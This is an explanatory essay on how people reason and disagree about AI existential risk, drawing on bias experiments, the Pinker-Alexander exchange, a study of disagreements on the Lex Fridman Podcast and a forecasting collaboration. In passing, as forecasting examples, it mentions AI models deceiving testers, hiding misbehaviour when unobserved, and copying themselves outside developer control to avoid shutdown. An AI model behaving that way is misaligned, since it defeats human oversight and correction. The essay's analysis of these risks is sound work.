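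People who accuse others of letting incentives shape their opinions are often more confident than the evidence justifies. In Field's survey, industry respondents' average agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Money could explain that pattern, but people who fear AI may also avoid jobs building it. The survey also had only about eighteen industry respondents. In a much broader survey, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

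The accusation also fits opposite statements. Critics say an AI executive who plays down extinction is protecting the business, and when the same executive warns of extinction, they call it marketing. The accusation therefore can't be used to tell which statement is sincere. Ng admits that motives are hard to guess and says that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

### Why the origin of a belief does not show it false

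The economist Robin Hanson, who is sceptical of imminent doom, argues in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that worried people expect the worst of AI because they treat it as a rival group. Hanson also admits to a personal disposition that probably makes strange minds seem less horrifying, then adds, “But this doesn’t obviously make me wrong about this.” That is a fair defence, and worried people can use it too, even if Hanson is right about the source of their fears.

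Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and he was right about the structure even though dreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry.

Origins do affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, makes this precise. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

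odds after hearing the claim = odds before × P(the person says it if it is true) / P(the person says it if it is false)

Suppose a car dealer calls every car reliable. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, so the fraction is 1 and the dealer's praise leaves the buyer's odds unchanged. Similarly, if an executive would predict safety whatever the evidence, or a campaigner would predict doom, a listener should disregard the prediction and examine the reasons given for it. Learning that someone would make the same prediction regardless is not evidence for the opposite view.

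Researchers who study bias also have opinions. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the moralisation study, described AI as “despite all the hype and doom, normal technology” in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. A reader who disagrees has a reason to check how the team interpreted its results, but whether the 42% figure is correct depends on the data.

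These explanations are most useful for examining one's own opinions, because people know their own history better than a stranger's. An awkward answer to any of the questions below is a reason to recheck the arguments, starting with the ones that were easiest to accept.

- Did the opinion come before the first serious argument for it, and has it changed since?
- Do all the expected benefits point one way and all the expected harms the same way, as they would if liking or disliking had decided both?
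- What picture comes to mind first, and did it come from a film, an advertisement or evidence?
- Is the opposing claim false, or does it only sound silly?
- Which friends, colleagues, voters or employers would be unhappy about a change of mind, and what would it cost?
- Would proof that superintelligence was safe, or that it was deadly, change the policy the person supports?

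## Noticing how opinions are defended against contrary evidence

Even people who have worked out where an opinion came from will find it difficult to treat new evidence fairly, because people tend to be less critical of evidence they like. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Psychologists have studied it mainly on political topics such as the death penalty and gun control, where many people already hold firm opinions.

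### Experiments on judging evidence

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so the same design supported deterrence for some and contradicted it for others. Students on both sides still judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing, which the researchers called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against.

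Later researchers have repeatedly found the biased ratings, but they have found the hardening of attitudes less consistently. Lord and colleagues had measured hardening by asking students how much their attitudes had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, they found it mainly in people's own reports of change, and found little when they compared attitudes before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence hardened people's views. People on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the evidence they read.

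In experiments published in 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer on opposing arguments, and used much of that time to think of objections. Taber and Lodge called this disconfirmation bias. When students chose what to read knowing only the source, such as the National Rifle Association, they mostly chose arguments from their own side. Attitudes hardened most among students who had strong opinions and knew a lot about politics. Taber and colleagues found the same uneven scrutiny on other issues in a 2009 follow-up, but Guess and Coppock did not find the hardening in their experiment on gun control.

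Checking evidence carefully is reasonable, but it becomes biased when people check only the evidence against their own view. When researchers report that a model deceived its testers, a sceptic may ask whether the instructions pushed it to do so. When a company reports that its new model behaves better, a worried reader may ask whether the model had noticed it was in a test. Both are good questions, whichever view the reader holds.

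Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers helps. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. But 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime in different cities. On that version, numerate people did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan proposed that they did the harder calculation only when they disliked the easy answer, which he called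 motivated numeracy.

This result became popular as proof that clever people are the most biased, but it has not replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a large replication, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested a large, representative sample of Americans. Neither team found that more numerate people were more biased. A mathematician's opinion about superintelligence therefore deserves no extra suspicion just because mathematicians are good with numbers.

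### The saucers that did not come

The most famous story about people defending a belief comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the believers had done little to win converts until then, but now they eagerly spread the news that their goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood.

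Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash and change something to relieve the discomfort. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had lost his job over the prophecy, so admitting that it was false would have been painful. Converting other people would have reassured him.

The book's account is now in serious doubt. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened files from Festinger's papers to argue that the group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Martin's messages from aliens had told her to spread the news, and Laughead had published letters about them in a magazine. After the prophecy failed, the group fell apart. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected saucermen to pick her up physically, and 24 later volumes of her teachings neither describe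 nor defend the prophecy.

The researchers had also influenced what they claimed to observe. The group revered Riecken, one of the researchers, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he openly doubted Martin's first explanation, left the house, then returned and said his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

Kelly uses a narrow test of persistence, counting only continued belief in the specific prophecy. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, and that a flawed study does not disprove the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory has other evidence behind it, but one of its standard experiments did not produce the predicted result when 39 laboratories ran it in 2024. They asked students to write essays against their own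 views, and students who felt free to refuse did not change their minds more than those who did not feel free to.

Studies of other religious groups also fit Festinger's account poorly. Kelly cites work on a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less after theirs. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team illustrates the theory better than the saucer group does, because the team promoted the theory with great success after its own prediction failed.

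People whose forecasts about AI fail may therefore behave less dramatically than the book suggests. They might give up the date and keep the wider belief, as Martin did. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the wider belief relied on the date.

### How good reasoning can push people apart

Two people can also reason correctly from the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. Suppose Asha and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. Then a lab announces that it caught its model misbehaving.

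Asha thinks an announcement like this is twice as likely if AI is dangerous, because models with bad aims misbehave more. Ben thinks it is half as likely if AI is dangerous, because a truly dangerous model would hide what it was doing, and catching one suggests that monitoring works. A credence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by each person's ratio:

Asha: 1 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, which is a credence of 67%

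Ben: 1 × ½ = ½, or odds of 1 to 2, which is a credence of 33%

The arithmetic is right in both cases. Asha and Ben disagree about what the announcement means because they have different beliefs about how a dangerous model behaves. Researchers can study that question directly, for example by training a model to have a hidden fault and seeing whether testers find it.

Bayes' rule also determines how Asha and Ben must update if no announcement comes. Suppose Asha had put the chance of one within a year at 60% if AI is dangerous and 30% if it is not, while Ben had put it at 30% and 60%. After a year without an announcement, Asha's odds that AI is dangerous become 40 to 70, so her credence must fall to 36%, while Ben's must rise to 64%. Someone who would grow more worried with or without an announcement, or calmer in both cases, has broken the rule. An example is someone who would grow more worried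 either way because they think a caught model proves danger and an uncaught one must be hiding.

The same reasoning partly excuses the students in the death penalty experiment. A physicist who hears that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine rightly suspects the experiment before doubting the laws of physics. Lord and colleagues accepted that people may use a well-founded belief to judge a new study. They objected that students who had dismissed one study because of their belief then treated the other study as extra support for it, which uses the belief as evidence for itself.

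### An hour of argument at Harvard

Researchers have rarely measured how opinions about superintelligence change as people listen to arguments. One attempt took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, with the self-selected audience that had already put the risk far above the 2023 researchers' estimate. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

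About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two adjacent ones. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* groups the changes by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

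| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly with people's familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who knew less about it tended to give higher estimates. Newcomers should change their estimates more, since people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. The experts may also have had better answers to Soares, or firmer opinions to protect. Only two experts changed their estimates, so the group's downward shift could easily be chance.

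Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. Newcomers gained the most, 0.8 points on average. The paper treats the increase as a sign of genuine updating, because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But a newcomer who has spent an hour learning that the question is difficult and disputed could reasonably leave less sure. A fluent speaker may make people feel they understand a subject better than they do.

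The event had no control group that answered the survey twice without hearing the talk, or that heard an equally skilled sceptic argue the opposite case. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers to please the speaker or fit in. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the study. The figures show that some opinions moved that evening, mostly towards the speaker's, but not how much of the movement came from the quality of the arguments.

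### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander have interpreted the same evidence differently for years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in a 2022 discussion with both. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he writes that Pinker and several others were more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate.

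Pinker declined, writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that formal debates reward clever insults and depend on who is in the audience. He also explained why he thinks most scenarios of doom are preposterous. In his view, people who fear these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can grow from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. However fast a machine thinks, he argues, it still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence does not bring a desire for power with it.

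Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case needs no special theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to expect that at or below the human level. He also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

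Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in Robbins's satirical commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Robbins notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation. They differ over who would end up in control. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over that control.

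Alexander is more convincing about whether AI will keep improving, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support him. Pinker's argument is stronger on whether a smarter AI could defeat humanity, since it would not automatically have the means to do so, and the need for experiments and factories could slow it down. His argument would be weaker if people gave AI systems laboratories and factories to run.

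One common way to defend an opinion against contrary evidence is to change the meaning of a word halfway through an argument. A sceptic can say that AI will never really reason, meaning that it will never solve new problems, and after it does, say that real reasoning requires consciousness. An enthusiast can promise superintelligence and later call a good coding assistant superintelligent. In their exchange, Pinker and Alexander had the simpler problem of using different definitions. Pinker attacked the idea of "perfect omniscience", but Alexander defended only the claim that AI will become smarter than people, which could be true even if perfect omniscience is impossible.

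People also remember predictions selectively. Alexander's letter lists doubts about AI progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and sets them beside Alexander's correct forecast from 2022. Pinker's second reply opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which AI kills nearly everyone. Pinker remarks that 2027, the year Alexander and his co-authors considered most likely, is about six weeks away, though he adds that their median dates were later. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030. Each man emphasized forecasts that made the other look bad, and neither selection is enough to judge a forecasting record.

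Both sides make personal attacks, though not equally direct ones. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would impugn Pinker's honour after dealing with the arguments. He had earlier accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker rejected the accusation and insisted that he attacks ideas, not people. But he had earlier criticized people worried about AI as a group. In a passage published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused them of a "bad epistemic habit" of piling one doubtful assumption on another. This criticism is about how they reason, and readers can check it by examining the assumptions.

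Both sides of the wider dispute also accuse each other of hidden motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that accused people warning about AI of running a paid campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation for their own reasons.

The best way to test the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices is to see whether people without that motive give the same warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are not a plot to raise share prices,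 though people without a financial motive can also be wrong.

People also retreat to a weaker claim when criticized and return to the stronger one later. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a castle whose defenders farm the open land, the bailey, but run to the tower, the motte, when attacked. Alexander helped popularize the term. A worried person might argue that extinction is nearly certain, defend only the claim that it is possible, and then go back to calling it nearly certain. A dismissive person might do the same by calling AI useless but defending only the claim that companies exaggerate. Permanently giving up the stronger claim is different, because it is the right response to a good objection.

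The public exchange seems to have settled little. Four days after Pinker's second reply, Shermer (2026) introduced a podcast with him, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, by asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where the estimates of extinction come from. Private conversation may work better. In his introduction to an email exchange, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania says that talking to Pinker and to Robin Hanson shifted his views "quite a bit". But Hanania was still forming an opinion and had no public challenge to answer.

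### Warning signs and remedies

Warning signs include becoming more certain after seeing mixed evidence, looking for mistakes only in articles one disagrees with, and being able to recite an opponent's failed predictions but none of one's own. People who notice these signs in themselves usually resolve to be more objective, but that does not seem to help. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The instruction did not reduce their bias. Bias largely disappeared among other students, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

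A person who dismisses a worrying result from an AI test because the researchers set up an artificial situation should ask whether they would accept a reassuring result from the same test.

Another remedy is to write down, before the evidence arrives, what would change one's mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics offer no standard argument that anyone can answer. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the matter, but it is a fair demand to make of any camp. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. Nobody can wait to observe human extinction and then update, but most theories about superintelligence also imply something about the weaker systems that come before it. Conditions might look like these:

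| Present view | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would probably kill everyone | For three generations of models in a row, developers predict how each will behave when it believes nobody is watching, and outside testers find that they were right |
| Superintelligence would probably go well | More capable models hide misbehaviour more often, and attempts to train it out only make them hide it better |
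| Talk of superintelligence is mostly hype | Several large companies let AI run whole departments for a year without people checking its work, and the results are better than before |

Each condition for changing an opinion needs a deadline and an amount, such as lowering a probability from 20% to 10% if the condition is met by the end of 2029. A demand for proof that no AI could ever do harm is useless, because nobody could meet it. A promise to start worrying once an AI has killed a million people is also useless.

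People who bet on their opinions lose money if they are wrong. Pinker suggested betting on predictions people can verify, not on which speaker an audience prefers. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the two sides would have to bet on an earlier event that they forecast differently. Finding one can be hard even for people who try in good faith, and one long collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters barely changed either group's views.

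## Finding the point on which two people disagree

Before two people can bet on an early sign of danger, they have to work out what they disagree about. Suppose Mara says that superintelligent AI will probably ruin humanity, and Leo says this is nonsense. They could send each other articles for years without learning whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve, how it will behave, or what counts as ruin.

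### Sorting the premises

Mara and Leo should start by agreeing on an event and a date, since people who quote a p(doom) often differ on both. For example, they could each give a probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity before 2100.

Mara and Leo then each list the premises behind their own conclusion, including any that seem too obvious to mention. Each should be able to state the other's case in a way the other accepts.

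The next step is to sort the premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses five types, shown here with invented examples.

| Type | Example | What might settle a disagreement about it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A program that predicts text cannot be intelligent" | Agreeing on a meaning, or avoiding the word |
| Fact | "Today's models sometimes deceive their testers" | Checking the evidence |
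| Forecast | "AI will do most AI research by 2030" | Waiting, or finding earlier signs |
| Causal claim | "Learning from human writing makes an AI care about people" | Experiments |
| Value | "It would be terrible if machines replaced humanity" | Ethical argument or compromise, if anything |

People often answer one type of premise as though it were another. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Marc Andreessen argued that warnings of existential risk make no testable predictions, and that claims without testable predictions are closer to religion than to science. The first premise is factual, and someone could answer it by producing a testable prediction. The second is a definition, which a prediction would not answer. One possible reply to it is that a claim can be true before anyone knows how to test it.

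Finally, Mara and Leo separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if they settled the root. Suppose Mara wants governments to halt the training of larger models and Leo doesn't, and the only reason they disagree is that she expects superintelligence in five years and he expects it in fifty. Arguing about the halt won't settle it until they discuss the dates. To test whether their disagreement about the halt is derivative, they can ask whether they would still have it if they agreed about the dates.

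Two teams with opposed forecasts tried something similar in public when they jointly set out their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within a decade, which Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains what the *AI 2027* side sees as the biggest disagreement. That side expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. If that forecast is the main source of the disagreement, the two teams gain little by arguing over each supposed limit of AI in turn. Identifying the source does not resolve the disagreement, though. In a guide to their position in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor explain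 why a middle ground is hard to find and remark that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues applied this kind of sorting to a whole debate. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and premises. At each stage, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers to produce the final result. This yielded 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

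The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. They searched those pairs for the premises that clashed and marked each clash as root or derivative. The table compares what the guests talked about with what divided them. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

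| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5.5% | about 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal claims or forecasts. Less than a fifth were over facts, even though facts were the most common kind of premise, so showing Leo another list of things AI can already do may not change his mind. Pessimists often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists answered that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, or that AI, being designed by engineers rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would make it dangerous.

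Values may look unimportant only because people leave them unsaid. To reduce this problem, the models filled in unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they recorded were implied rather than stated. There were more clashes over values in arguments about AI companions, as one would expect. Values accounted for about a third of all clashes there, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that but preferred real human contact. These results are compatible with the evidence that many Americans object to everyday AI products on moral grounds, because the podcast guests were mostly experts, who may argue differently from the public.

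The study's main example compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) estimates are at opposite ends of the range. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them. He expects AI to reach cat-level intelligence before human-level intelligence, which would let engineers add safeguards at each stage, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. He also argues that people could use other AIs against one that went rogue, and that new technologies have always led people to develop countermeasures.

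Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible and compares it to a perpetual-motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. The software could rewrite itself and store parts of its code elsewhere, and humanity would get no second chance if control failed.

The models found seven clashes between these arguments and marked three as roots:

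- **Forecast:** Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal claim:** Can well-behaved AIs stop a rogue one and make its failure recoverable?
- **Fact:** Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to a disaster from which nobody can recover?

The models treated the other four disagreements, including the one between the jet-engine and perpetual-motion-machine analogies, as consequences of the forecast. Both men consider extinction unacceptable.

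This is more useful than knowing how far apart their estimates are, but a reader can simplify the disagreement further. In both the causal and the factual roots, LeCun rejects the same premise, that there is no second chance. The remaining dispute is about whether safety work can keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. The two conclusions may also be more compatible than the models judged. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet airlines manage the risk. Yampolskiy could be right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun could still be right that the risk is manageable, unless a single failure would leave no chance to recover.

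The percentages in the study depend heavily on the judgement of language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by models. They did not check the later sorting of clashes into types and roots, which can be debatable. For example, whether countermeasures will work against superintelligence could be classed as a forecast as easily as a fact.

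One podcast host also chose all the guests, and the thousands of pairs reuse fewer than 200 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this reuse when calculating their margins of error and still found an excess of causal claims and forecasts. But the pairing ignored dates, so a guest from 2019 could appear to disagree with one from 2025 when they had merely seen different evidence. Most importantly, the study covers only the reasons people gave in public. Someone whose opinion comes from fear for their career or a dislike of machines can still offer a causal argument on a podcast.

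### What the answer to a crux is worth

Mara and Leo cannot settle a forecast about 2100 now, so they need a related question that will have an answer soon. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter. Suppose they ask whether, by the end of 2030, an AI model will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there for a month.

Mara thinks there is a 20% chance that this will happen. If it does, she will put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30%, and if not, at 5%. Leo gives the event a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 1% if it happens and 0.02% if not. Their present estimates follow from these figures:

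risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

Mara: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

Leo: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02% = 0.118%

| | Mara | Leo | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0.118% | 9.88 percentage points |
| If the answer is yes | 30% | 1% | 29 points |
| If the answer is no | 5% | 0.02% | 4.98 points |

A yes would triple Mara's estimate and multiply Leo's by more than eight, and the gap between them in percentage points would almost triple. A no would halve Mara's estimate and cut Leo's to about a sixth, which would halve the gap. The ratio between their estimates would move in the opposite direction. Mara's estimate is now about 85 times Leo's, and it would be 30 times his after a yes and 250 times his after a no. They should decide in advance whether agreement means a smaller gap or a smaller ratio.

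To work out how much the crux would narrow the gap on average, they need a single probability for a yes. One way to combine their views is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Mara's odds are 1 to 4 and Leo's are 1 to 9:

√(1/4 × 1/9) = 1/6, or odds of 1 to 6, which is a probability of 1/7

expected gap = 1/7 × 29 + 6/7 × 4.98 = 8.41 points

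On average, learning the answer would close about 1.5 of the 9.88 points between them, or 15%. That is a larger share than most real cruxes would close.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, and a journal article on it followed in 2025. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The eleven worried participants included AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy,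 which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a large and productive population would not have counted.

The participants read, wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, most of which had a moderator. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

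| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

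Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the continuing disagreement. One was that the groups didn't understand each other. In a final survey, participants gave the best arguments for both sides, and their versions of the opposing case largely matched what the other group wrote. For example, the worried participants correctly reported the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many steps and that killing everyone is hard. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, but a basic misunderstanding can't explain such a large gap.

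Adversarial collaborations also normally end without agreement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars rarely gave up their theories but often understood the problem better afterwards. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". These results probably make the method look better than it is, because every respondent came from a project that had ended in publication or was close to it. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of both studies, has also long advocated adversarial collaboration.

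The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four questions got about an hour each. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting.

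Even this question would barely narrow the gap between two participants, given the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael, who was worried, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. She would raise that to 30.5% if testers reached this conclusion and lower it to 19.4% if they did not. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and would move only to 0.22% or 0.196%. On average, the answer would close about one of the 22.7 percentage points between them, or roughly 5%. Most of the expected convergence in the study came from worried participants lowering their estimates if no such evidence appeared. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

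The two groups also wanted different evidence. The table gives some of the most informative questions for each, all with a deadline of 2030.

| Group | Question | Median estimate if yes | Median estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Will the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sceptical | Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.75% | 0.19% |
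| Worried | Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 6% | 32.4% |
| Worried | Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 40% | 18.9% |

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would assume their trusted peers had learned something new. Relying on peers in this way is sensible, but it works only if some of them look at the evidence for themselves. It can also widen the disagreement between the groups. If the alignment researchers did not halve their estimates, worried participants would become more worried, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

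Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year, or if the government required testing before the release of AI systems. The median forecast that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 10% in the worried group and 20% among sceptics. The proofs of 2026 have made those forecasts out of date. But the worried group had said that such success would leave its median estimate at 20%, and the sceptics had said 0.12%, so by their own reckoning neither group should have become more worried.

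A crux can also mislead people if they do not say whether they are treating it as a cause or a sign. A strict new AI law might make catastrophe less likely, but its passage might also show that something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have considered everything that an event would tell them about the world. Mara and Leo should agree to do the same. Otherwise, they could give different answers even though they agree about the law's effects.

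Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried. But they differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among sceptics.

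The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI reducing human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median chance of at least one of these was 40% in the worried group and 30% among sceptics. The question changed both the event and the period, so we can't tell exactly how much each mattered. But when the institute kept the 2100 deadline and asked only whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were still 32% for the worried group and 1% for sceptics, so the longer period probably accounts for much of the agreement. People who call Leo's view complacent may be missing that he expects serious trouble, but centuries later.

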